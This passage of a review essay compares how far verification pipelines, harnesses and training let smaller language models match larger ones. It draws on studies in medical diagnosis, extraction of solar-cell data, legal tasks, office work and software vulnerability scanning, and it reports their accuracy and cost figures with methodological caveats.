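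GLEAN can also work as a gate. On a sample in which half of the smaller model's diagnoses were wrong, the half with the highest probabilities had an error rate of 16.8%. A gate that accepted only that half would therefore catch about 83% of the wrong diagnoses and reject about 17% of the right ones. Adding another guideline and comparing the case with rival diagnoses cut the error rate among accepted answers to 13.0%, which is still high for a decision about treatment.

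The improvement takes about 1.4 million tokens per case, roughly 160 times as many as one unchecked attempt. Each of the 16 attempts uses about 8,500 tokens, and checking it against three guidelines uses another 78,000. The model reads most of these tokens rather than writing them, and reading takes less computation per token, but the study gives no evidence that the small model wins with equal resources.

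Three clinicians reviewed 50 of the agent's cases along with GLEAN's confidence scores. They rated its overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5, and one said the scores helped show where to look. The study did not measure whether the scores improved their decisions. Every patient in the main test had one of three abdominal diseases, so the results may not carry over to an emergency department, where far more diagnoses are possible.

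### Written rules for checking scientific records

The third study changes the verifier model. In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns papers on perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon, into records with 97 fields. A generator fills in the fields, such as the order of the cell's layers or the spin speed used to apply a coating. A verifier then checks whether each value means the same thing as the one experts took from the same paper.

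Deciding whether two values agree is harder than matching text. Values can agree even if one uses a journal's abbreviation or a different unit, and a reversed ratio can look almost identical to the correct one but be wrong. Yao and colleagues wrote rules for these cases that list acceptable synonyms, compatible units and numerical tolerances, and define when order matters.

The experiment covered ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Phi families. Each model judged the same 9,700 fields from 100 papers, with and without the rules. In three of the four families, the smallest model with the rules agreed with the reference decisions more often than the largest model without them. In the fourth, the largest model without the rules was slightly ahead, but the difference could be due to chance.

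Model size mattered little on this task, which partly explains the result. Even without the rules, the larger model was less accurate than the smaller one in three of the four families, so the small models had little or no deficit to overcome. The rules narrowed the accuracy gaps between models and helped the weakest most, which suggests that knowing the field's conventions matters more here than general ability.

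OpenAI's o3 model made the reference decisions using the same written rules. A small model given those rules may therefore score higher partly because it matches o3's conventions, even where they are wrong. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this. As their main safeguard, they compared three OpenAI models, including o3, with human experts. When the models had the rules, their decisions differed from the experts' on only a few decisions per thousand. The researchers also audited o3's decisions field by field. These checks make o3 a reasonable stand-in for the experts, but the researchers did not compare the small open models with experts directly.

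The software also made 4,502 of the 9,700 decisions without the model, because at least one of the two values was blank. Of the roughly 5,200 remaining pairs, o3 had accepted about 89%, so a verifier that accepted every pair would agree with o3 on most of them. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of how well a verifier catches errors.

The rules mostly corrected verifiers that were too strict. Nearly every decision they changed went from rejection to acceptance, usually because the two values had the same meaning in different words. The rules did not help two models that already accepted almost every matching pair and erred by accepting wrong values. They lower a gate's false alarm rate but not its miss rate, and the miss rate has the larger effect on accepted accuracy. Yao and colleagues plan to add rules against false acceptance.

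Written rules were less effective for the generators, the models that fill in the records. All 18 improved when given instructions on how to choose and write down values. But they still attached values to the wrong device or processing step, and accuracy fell on some fields that depend on such links. A rule on how to write a concentration may not help the model work out which layer it belongs to.

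### The results by version of the claim

The table shows what each study found for the three comparisons. It leaves out escalation for Optum because escalation adds the large model to the small model's pipeline.

| | Fatehi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that changes | Generator | Generator, which also checks itself | Verifier |
| Help that the small model gets | Model judge and revision | 16 attempts and a guideline check | Written rules |
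| Measure of success | Passing the pipeline's own gate | Matching the diagnosis in the hospital record | Matching o3's audited decisions |
| Small with help against large without | Tie, 75.2% to 74.8% | Small ahead, 76.6% to 58.9% | Small ahead in three families, near tie in one |
| Both with the same help | Large far ahead, 98.4% to 75.2% | Near tie, 78.3% for the large model and 76.6% for the small | Rules narrow the differences between models |
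| Equal resources | Large ahead, with more passing notes at a lower cost | Not tested | Not tested |

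## Expert-task experiments that add a pipeline to a given model

In most experiments on expert work, researchers build a pipeline around a single model and report how much its score rises (S₁ − S₀ in the earlier notation). A large rise shows that the pipeline helps that model, but whether the pipeline can replace a larger model also depends on L₀ and L₁, the larger model's scores on the same cases. Some researchers ran their pipeline on several models, so their results allow this comparison even where they did not make it.

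A pipeline also changes several things at once. It may give the model more attempts, divide the task into steps, look up information the model lacks, or check the answers. Each of these can raise the score, so an experiment needs controls to isolate the effect of checking. The control for extra attempts is a simple vote among the same number of answers.

### Legal exam questions and the majority vote

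Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, used this control. They work at Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal information. Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from five legal benchmarks, one of them a bar exam. Each model wrote up to 16 answers per question, and the researchers compared three ways of using them:

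- a vote, which returns the most common answer
- best-of-N selection, in which a verifier scores every finished answer and the system returns the highest-scoring one
- tree search, in which a verifier scores partial answers and the model continues only the promising ones

With general-purpose verifiers, only the three-billion-parameter model did better than its own vote on average, by about 1.4%. The larger models gained nothing or did slightly worse.

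A majority vote is hard to beat when a question has few options. If a model answers a certain yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of 15 answers is right 95% of the time. To beat the vote, a verifier that picks one of the 15 must be right more often than that, even though four or five of them are wrong on average and overrating just one can make it pick a wrong answer. A verifier can improve accuracy more on questions that the model usually gets wrong, but most of the answers it reads for those questions support the wrong option.

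A verifier has more chance to improve on a vote when questions have many options. The right option might get 20% of the answers and a tempting wrong one 30%, with the rest scattered. The vote would usually fail, but about three of 16 answers would be right, and the verifier could select one of them. On a benchmark with 32 options per question, the 70-billion-parameter model improved on its vote by a relative 10.2% with best-of-N selection and 12.4% with tree search. The model scored about 20% on this benchmark in the study's tuning runs, so these gains probably amount to two or three more right answers per 100 questions.

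Better verifiers helped the smaller models more. The strongest was a 70-billion-parameter verifier that Thomson Reuters had trained partly on legal material. With best-of-N selection, it improved on the vote by 4.5% for the smallest model, 2.2% for the middle one and 1.2% for the largest. For the largest model, almost all of the average gain came from the benchmark with 32 options, and best-of-N selection did worse than the vote on three of the other four.

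All of these gains come from checking, since the vote had the same number of attempts. But the system is not small, because it pairs a three-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter verifier. Romano and colleagues treat the methods as equal in computation because a verifier only reads, which they estimate takes little computation compared with writing. Their estimate assumes that the generator reprocesses all the earlier text for every new word. Most systems store the intermediate results instead, which greatly reduces the computation needed for writing, so a verifier with over 20 times as many parameters as the generator could easily account for most of the total.

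The study also covers only multiple-choice questions. A lawyer's memo has no fixed set of answers to vote on, so a simple vote cannot replace checking there.

### A simulated panel of doctors

Medical pipelines often divide the work among several roles. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another chooses the tests that best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis.

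The researchers built their test from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient and must request everything else. A second model, which has the full case file, provides only what the system requests. If the file lacks a requested test result, this model generates a plausible one, so that a missing result does not reveal which tests matter. A third model grades the diagnosis, and software estimates the cost of the visits and tests.

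| | Correct diagnoses | Cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The comparison with physicians is weak evidence about ordinary practice. The 21 physicians were generalists who each worked alone and could not use search engines or other reference material, and the journal had chosen the cases for their difficulty. None of the patients was healthy, so the test could not measure how often the system finds a disease that is not there.

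A single panel raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9% and lowered its costs, but only the reduction in cost was statistically significant. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 alone pursued a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

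These savings come from dividing the work and perhaps partly from the instructions. When o3 worked alone, its prompt included instructions to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but did not mention cost. Adding a sentence about cost might have saved some of the money without a panel. The highest accuracy, 85.5%, also required more attempts, because several panels worked on each case and another panel chose among their diagnoses. Two of the five roles check the others' work, but the versions of the system differ in budget and number of panels rather than in roles, so their scores cannot be used to measure what the checking contributed.

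The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several developers, and weaker models tended to gain most. But without the panel, GPT-4o scored 29 points below o3, a gap nearly three times the average gain.

### The same panel with other models

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) got very different results from the same design. In *GraphDx*, they tested MAI-DxO with three open models on 200 cases based on medical exam questions (MedQA) and 200 from real hospital records (MIMIC-IV). They compared it with each model alone and with their own system, GraphDx. The table shows the share of cases in which the diagnosis scored at least 8 out of 10.

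| Model | Cases | Alone | MAI-DxO | GraphDx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Exam | 67.8% | 75.0% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Hospital | 56.8% | 45.0% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K2 | Exam | 66.8% | 64.0% | 93.2% |
| Kimi K2 | Hospital | 54.2% | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | Exam | 65.7% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | Hospital | 50.3% | 30.8% | 82.2% |

MAI-DxO lowered the success rate in five of the six comparisons, and the drop was largest with Llama 3.3, the smallest of the three models. On the exam cases, the share of Llama's answers that the grader considered harmful rose from 12.5% to 42.3%. The panel took about 17 turns per case, compared with about four for Llama alone, so it seems to have had trouble reaching a diagnosis.

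Tan and colleagues explain that such a complicated set of roles requires a model that follows instructions well. If so, the Microsoft team's finding that weaker models gain most would hold only above a certain level of ability. But Tan's team used different cases and a different simulator, and it was testing a rival to its own system and may not have tuned MAI-DxO as carefully as Microsoft did. Still, in the coding experiments, too, a harness could suit one model and not another.

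GraphDx asks less of the model. DeepSeek-V3 first builds a map of diseases, their typical features and the tests that reveal them. Each feature has a weight for each disease, which is positive if patients usually have it and negative if they rarely do. During a case, the model extracts the patient's findings, and a program calculates a score for each disease:

score = Σ (weights of features that are present) − *λ* × Σ (weights of features that are absent)

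*λ* sets how much a missing feature counts against a disease. Suppose a hallmark feature has a weight of 3, a common one has a weight of 1, and *λ* is 0.5. If a patient has the hallmark feature but not the common one, the disease scores 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The program also ranks possible tests by how well they would distinguish between the leading diseases, relative to their cost and invasiveness. The model receives these rankings and selects the next step.

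The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributes. On the exam cases, Llama succeeded 65.7% of the time alone and 71.5% when it made up its own summary instead of using the map. It reached 77.5% with the real map but no scoring by the program, and 88.3% with both. The gain therefore comes from retrieval and from giving part of the reasoning to a program, and GraphDx has no step that checks a finished diagnosis.

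Llama with GraphDx beats DeepSeek-V3 alone by about 20 points on the exam cases, and it nearly ties with DeepSeek-V3 when both use GraphDx, although DeepSeek-V3 has far more parameters in total. This is weaker evidence that a harness can replace scale than it looks, because Llama was only two points behind on these cases without GraphDx. Llama with GraphDx also uses a map that DeepSeek-V3 wrote, so the system contains some of the larger model's knowledge.

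The map may also fit the test unusually well. GraphDx raised DeepSeek-V3's average score on the ten-point scale by 1.7 for the full set of hospital cases, but by only 1.0 for those whose disease was missing from the map.

### Stroke treatment with fixed steps

Doctors treating acute stroke must choose quickly among a drug that dissolves the clot, a procedure that removes it, and standard medical care. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided this decision into steps. DeepSeek-R1 first summarizes the case. The model under test then goes through four diagnostic questions based on clinical guidelines and chooses one of four options, the last being that the patient does not have this type of stroke.

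The researchers tested six open models on about 1,900 cases from two hospitals and from published case reports. The table shows how often each model chose the right treatment.

| Model | Alone | With the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M1-14B | 57.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.9% | 73.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.4% | 82.5% |
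| DeepSeek-R1-671B | 68.5% | 83.0% |

The best 32-billion-parameter model with the framework scores about the same as GPT-OSS-120B alone, 73.4% to 72.4%. When both use the framework, the larger model leads by nine points. The Optum clinical-note study found the same pattern. The framework's help has limits, since GPT-OSS-20B did worse with it than any other model did alone.

The answers also became safer. On average, the share of cases with invented information fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an important omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. These improvements are large, but the framework has no check that could withhold the answers that still contain invented information.

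The gain in treatment accuracy came from dividing the work and from the guidelines behind the four steps. Writing out those steps added an average of 6.3 points across the models compared with answering directly, and the fixed options added 3.8. The summary added only 0.6, so little of the small models' improvement in choosing treatments came from the large model that wrote it. For the cause of the stroke, however, the summary raised accuracy by 4.1 points, and the fixed options lowered it by 5.1.

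Part of the benefit of fixed options may come from grading, because a choice among four options leaves less to interpret than free text. A model working alone answered in free text, which an automated grader had to interpret. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this grader may have made mistakes with ambiguous answers.

The team also gave DeepSeek-R1's recommendations to twelve physicians, who chose the right treatment 73.1% of the time without them and 88.6% with them. Junior doctors who were not stroke specialists improved from 60.0% to 84.6%. This is good evidence for giving doctors a capable assistant, but the assistant was the largest model in the study.

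### Checking a diagnosis against a disease profile

In *VeriDx*, Cao and Chen (2026) built a system that checks the model's work. They used 2,563 guidelines and reference documents to create a profile of nearly every lung disease. Each profile lists the findings that support or contradict the disease, diseases that resemble it, the tests it calls for, and the conditions a doctor should meet before diagnosing it. Physicians reviewed the profiles.

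The model receives a case in three stages. After each of the first two, it lists possible diseases and orders tests, and a verifier compares both with the profiles. The verifier can add a disease the model overlooked or a test it should have ordered. It can remove a disease only if the case contains clear evidence against it. A finding that nobody has looked for counts as unknown rather than absent.

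The test used 188 complex hospital cases. A model judge compared the answers with experts' notes and scored them from 0 to 1. With the pipeline, the score for the final diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.71 for GPT-5.5, from 0.59 to 0.71 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.60 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6.

As with GLEAN, most of this gain comes from the retrieved guidelines. When the researchers removed the profiles but kept the rest of the system, GPT-5.5 scored 0.62, close to its result without VeriDx.

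Extra information about the patient may explain some of the rest. The model receives results only for ordered tests, so when the verifier adds a test, the model has more information before it decides. GPT-5.5's score for planning tests rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but part of that increase is automatic, because the score goes up when the required tests are ordered and adding them is part of the verifier's job.

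Cao and Chen tested small models only without the system. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B, had an accuracy score of 0.56 on the staged cases before any checking, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.5. Both found a similar share of the expected diagnoses, so GPT-5.5 probably lost points by adding too many others.

### A small model that learns from its answers

A small model can also improve without any pipeline. In *CDPR*, Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to order tests one at a time and then give a diagnosis. They rewarded good decisions along the way as well as correct diagnoses, because a reward for correct diagnoses alone would be the same for a wasteful investigation as for an efficient one.

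During training, the method looks for moments when the model hesitates, meaning that repeated samples suggest different next steps. It tries several of these steps and plays each one forward for a few turns. Each outcome gets a score *U*, which is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, minus penalties for the number of tests, their price and requests for unavailable tests. The reward for the step the model actually took is

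reward = average *U* after this step − average *U* across the alternatives

The model therefore learns which test was worth ordering without any doctor having to label the steps.

| | MIMIC-IV | ClinicalBench | Private hospital data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 32.4% | 44.9% | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded only for the diagnosis | 47.3% | 51.7% | 29.4% | 42.8% |
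| Qwen3-4B with CDPR | 53.1% | 59.1% | 30.1% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9% | 56.0% | 37.0% | 45.3% |

On average, the trained small model was more accurate than GPT-5.4, and its tests cost $24 a case, compared with $50 for GPT-5.4. Three existing systems in which several medical agents discuss each case averaged only 38% to 40% accuracy.

The small model's lead depends on MIMIC-IV, the source of the training cases, where it was ten points ahead. Across the other two sets, GPT-5.4 averaged 46.5% and the small model 44.6%. On the private hospital data, which the researchers consider the hardest, GPT-5.4 led by seven points.

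The gain came from training, and no check operates when the model sees a new patient. Checking was still part of the training, because the rewards depended on comparing each diagnosis with a known answer. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, similarly trained Kimi K3 further by grading its work on realistic legal assignments. For an organization with thousands of past cases and known outcomes, training a model on them may be a better use of the data than building a step to check answers. The organization could also do both, since a trained model's answers can still be checked.

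### Office work checked against source files

The clearest evidence that checking itself helps comes from office tasks. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a system on five benchmarks in which an agent must produce reports, spreadsheets or code from a folder of files. The largest, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks from banking, law and consulting. The same model writes and checks the work, so the checker has no extra knowledge from a stronger model. It also has no access to the grading criteria.

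The model attempts each task ten times. A separate copy then searches the files for evidence to settle the claims on which the attempts disagree, and another tries to disprove the claims on which they all agree. A third copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

In the paper's illustration, the task is to find a company's revenue in its final financial report. Two attempts give 100 million from a draft, and one gives 120 million from the final version. Voting would produce the wrong figure, but the version history shows that the final report replaced the draft. All three attempts give the amount in dollars, but the second investigator finds that the report is in euros.

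Both problems appeared in real attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 in APEX-Agents. When ten attempts agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

The table shows average scores across the five benchmarks. Every method after the first row used the same ten attempts, so differences among these methods do not come from more attempts.

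| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Attempt most consistent with the others | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, which only reads the attempts | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Plain checker with access to the files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choice only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choice and correction | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best attempt, chosen with the grader's scores | 62.7 | 63.1 |

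Making extra attempts and choosing among them by vote added less than one point. Checking added several more, and how the checker worked mattered as much as its access to the files. Correcting the chosen attempt then added about two points. One of the five benchmarks grades spreadsheets without a model judge, by recalculating them and comparing the cells with a reference. Scores on that benchmark rose by more than four points with each model.

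Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. With Opus, the average was 54.3 with only the investigator of disagreements and 52.6 with only the investigator of shared claims. Putting both investigations into one conversation lowered the average by 0.8 points.

Removing the written guidance on what to check lowered the score by 2.3 points. This guidance consists of 18 short texts written by people, some with scripts, on topics such as how to read a spreadsheet's formulas or what kinds of errors a whole set of attempts tends to share. When the model wrote its own guidance from graded failures on practice tasks, it did better on new tasks than with the human version. Producing guidance this way requires graded examples, as does CDPR's training.

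Errors that all the attempts share remain difficult to catch. Choosing among attempts gained the system 6.1 points on APEX-Agents tasks where the answers differed but only 0.6 where they were the same. The investigator that checks shared claims never rejected a correct one. But in about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result and the mistake was in a later step.

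The researchers did not compare Flash with VeriHarness to Opus without it, but their figures allow it. Google sells Flash as its faster, cheaper line, and neither company publishes the size of its model. On average, Flash with the harness beats Opus alone, 53.4 to 49.6. Most of that lead comes from APEX-Agents, where Flash was already 12 points ahead before any checking. On the other four benchmarks, where Opus is the stronger model, the averages are:

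| | One attempt | With VeriHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 58.2 |

Flash with the harness ties with Opus alone, and Opus leads by about five points when both have it.

The tie also required a lot of computing. The team spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each. Ten attempts at a task cost about $40 on average, and choosing among them adds $1.44 with Flash or $3.92 with Opus. Correcting the choice costs about three times as much as choosing. Flash with the harness would be cheaper than one Opus attempt only if a Flash attempt cost less than a tenth as much.

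### Cheap judges for legal documents

Legal documents take a lot of work to check because they have to meet many requirements. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced a test that gives an agent an instruction and a client's documents and asks for a finished piece of legal work. The agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion on the task's list, and many lists have more than 50.

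Agents still score low on this benchmark, and price is a weak predictor of their scores. Vals AI's ranking lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 16.25% for $7.33 a task, MiMo V2.6 Flash at 13.33% for $0.09, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.17% for $21.81. A cheap model may therefore be only slightly behind an expensive one before anyone adds a pipeline, but a perfect gate would have to reject most of what any of these models writes.

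In *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) asked how cheap the judge can be. The team came from Harvey and LangChain, which makes software for building agents. They had an agent complete 40 of the benchmark's tasks, with 2,348 criteria in total. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the work on each criterion separately, and the team treated its verdicts as correct. The table shows how often two cheaper judges passed work that Opus had failed on the same criterion, which is their miss rate if Opus was right.

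| Judge | One criterion at a time | Whole list at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.7% | 15.6% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash missed far fewer faults than Haiku, and the team estimated that it was 60 to 1,000 times cheaper than the large judges. Judging the whole list at once cut costs about tenfold for any given model. Although DeepSeek is cheap to run, it is not a small model.

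The team then rewrote DeepSeek's instructions to make it split each criterion into parts and refuse a pass when the evidence was unclear. The miss rate fell from 10.7% to 9.5% for single criteria and from 15.6% to 14.2% for whole lists. They based the new instructions on DeepSeek's disagreements with Opus in the same experiment, so the improvement may be smaller on new documents.

No lawyer judged the work in this comparison, and the reference itself is uncertain. GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus on 95.7% of the criteria, but the tasks averaged 59 criteria each. If the disagreements were independent, the two judges would agree on every criterion for only about 8% of tasks. When a single failed criterion rejects a document, whether it passes could therefore depend on which of two of the strongest judges is used.

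## Reports from systems in use

Software security is one of the few expert fields in which outsiders routinely judge an AI system's work. Companies scan widely used programs for flaws an attacker could exploit and report them to the programs' maintainers, who decide whether each report is right. A confirmed flaw usually gets a public identifier, called a CVE, and a credit to whoever found it.

These reports concern real code, and people spend working time handling them. But nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so nobody can calculate what share a system missed. Two systems rarely search the same code with the same budget, and most published comparisons come from companies that sell one of the systems.

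The main dispute began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, citing its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. AISLE, which sells its own system for finding and repairing such flaws, replied the same day. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in cybersecurity lies in the system around the model. Anthropic also uses such a system, which ranks files by how likely they are to contain flaws and then validates what the model finds. Both sides use checks, so the dispute is about how much the model matters when checks are in place.

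### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

Anthropic had showcased a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. Fort gave eight cheaper models the function that contains the flaw, along with a description of what the function does and where its input comes from, and asked them to assess it. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20B, uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

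The models did much worse on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Only GPT-OSS-120B explained it fully, even though the instructions hinted at its location. Qwen3-32B had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20B still reported a flaw in the function after FreeBSD had repaired it. Fort ran six models three times on each version of the code. The table shows how often they reported a flaw.

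| Model | Flawed code | Repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. A program that answered "flawed" every time would have matched three of the six models. The models had worked out how much room the original function left for incoming data, so they were not simply guessing. But on the repaired code, they often argued that a length could be negative, which the code's definitions rule out.

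In the odds form used earlier, a report from these models multiplies the odds of a real flaw by only 1.5 (18/18 divided by 12/18). Since very few functions in a large program contain a serious flaw, nearly all reports from such a scan would be false alarms. Fort accepts this and sees it as a reason to build a system that filters the reports.

He had also tested more than 25 models on a short Java program that looks unsafe but is not. GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek R1 got it right, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got it wrong. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that made no mistakes on the two FreeBSD versions, also got it wrong. These results suggest that size is a poor guide to performance on a single small task. They provide little evidence about checking, because the models worked without any checks.

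### Finding the flaw in a whole file

Another objection is that Fort had already done the hardest part by choosing the function. Semgrep, which also sells tools for scanning code, tested this in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It asked five models to find the vulnerability, first in the whole file and then in the single function, with eight runs each. The table shows how often four of the models reported the FreeBSD flaw as their main finding.

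| Model | Whole file | Function only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, never found the flaw in the whole file, and Semgrep gives conflicting counts for the single function.

Selecting the function for the models raised the number of successful runs from 2 of 32 to 31 of 32. Large models needed this help as much as smaller ones, so a test on isolated code cannot show which model would find the flaw in practice. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

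Semgrep concludes that no model found either showcased flaw without extremely revealing hints. This understates its own results for FreeBSD, where most models recognised the problem once they had the right function, although the highest score also required them to state the exact extent of the error. The conclusion fits the OpenBSD flaw better, since no model fully explained it from the whole file. Given only the function, Opus, Qwen and DeepSeek R1 each did so in only one of eight runs. In another run, DeepSeek R1 described the flaw correctly but concluded that the code was safe.

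Semgrep found that having software pick out suspicious code with fixed rules, then asking a model about it, consistently worked better than giving the model a whole file.

### One scanner with six models

A week after his first post, Fort answered the objection about searching with an open-source scanner, which he describes in *System Over Model*. It processes each file in three steps:

- A model writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it.
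- A second call looks for flaws, using the briefing and examples of common memory errors.
- Several rounds of sceptical review try to dismiss each finding, with the option of searching the rest of the code, and a final call makes the decision.

By default, GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time, does all three. Fort also ran five other models through the scanner on files that contained known flaws:

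| Model | Showcased FreeBSD flaw | 26-year-old FreeBSD flaw | OpenSSL flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 9 |

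This test comes close to comparing models with the same checks. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the more expensive models found more, but GPT-OSS-120B nearly tied with GPT-5.4 at about a sixtieth of the price. With three or four runs per flaw, small differences are weak evidence. The six models did not include Mythos, so the test does not show how much it would have found with the same scanner.

The choice of flaws also favours the small models. The test included the 26-year-old flaw because GPT-5.4-nano had discovered it. Fort chose the OpenSSL flaw because the scanner detected it more reliably than the other OpenSSL flaws AISLE had discovered. He expects the scanner to miss many of AISLE's more complex findings.

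The scanner raised fewer false alarms than the models had on isolated code, but it missed the real flaw more often. Three models took part in both tests. On isolated code, they found the showcased flaw in all nine runs and reported a flaw in the repaired version in four of nine. With the scanner, they found the flaw in six of nine runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired version in one of nine. A report from the scanner therefore multiplied the odds of a real flaw by 6, compared with 2.25 for a report on isolated code.

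These counts are small, and the models now had to read a whole file. Fort also counted only false reports of this flaw, so the scanner may have raised other false alarms in the repaired file.

The harness probably helped GPT-5.4 find the flaw, too. Given the whole file, the model identified the flaw in two of eight runs with Semgrep's plain instructions and in all three runs with AISLE's scanner. The scoring differed, since Semgrep counted only the main finding. If the difference is real, it must come from the briefing and the examples, because the review step can only remove findings. As in the coding experiments, part of the apparent gain from checking comes from other parts of the harness.

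### From known flaws to a whole operating system

Fort then ran the scanner with GPT-5.4-nano on the kernel of the FreeBSD operating system. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with help from coding assistants.

Some of these were real. The maintainer of FreeBSD's network file system confirmed one bug and prepared to commit a fix. The security team began investigating the 26-year-old flaw, for which AISLE had supplied a test that reproduced the error. A cheap model can thus find new flaws in a large, actively maintained program, contrary to the objection that it can only recognise flaws someone else has located.

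Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were real, and nobody reviewed most of the others, so the scanner's accuracy on the findings it accepted is unknown. People and coding assistants made the final selection, so the small model did not work alone.

Running the models for the FreeBSD and OpenBSD scans and all the comparisons cost less than $100 in total. Fort's estimate that GPT-5.4-nano is about 100 times cheaper than Mythos is less certain, because he assumed Mythos would cost five times as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Neither figure includes the time people spent reviewing the findings, and neither comes from a comparison with equal resources.

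Others have tried to reproduce the results. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B. At first, both seemed to miss the showcased flaw. A single miss by GPT-OSS-20B would not be surprising, since it also missed the flaw in one of Fort's three runs. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports making progress on several Mythos findings by giving GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the code in sections. This is evidence that Mythos may not be necessary, but not that a small model is enough.

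### AISLE's record of confirmed flaws

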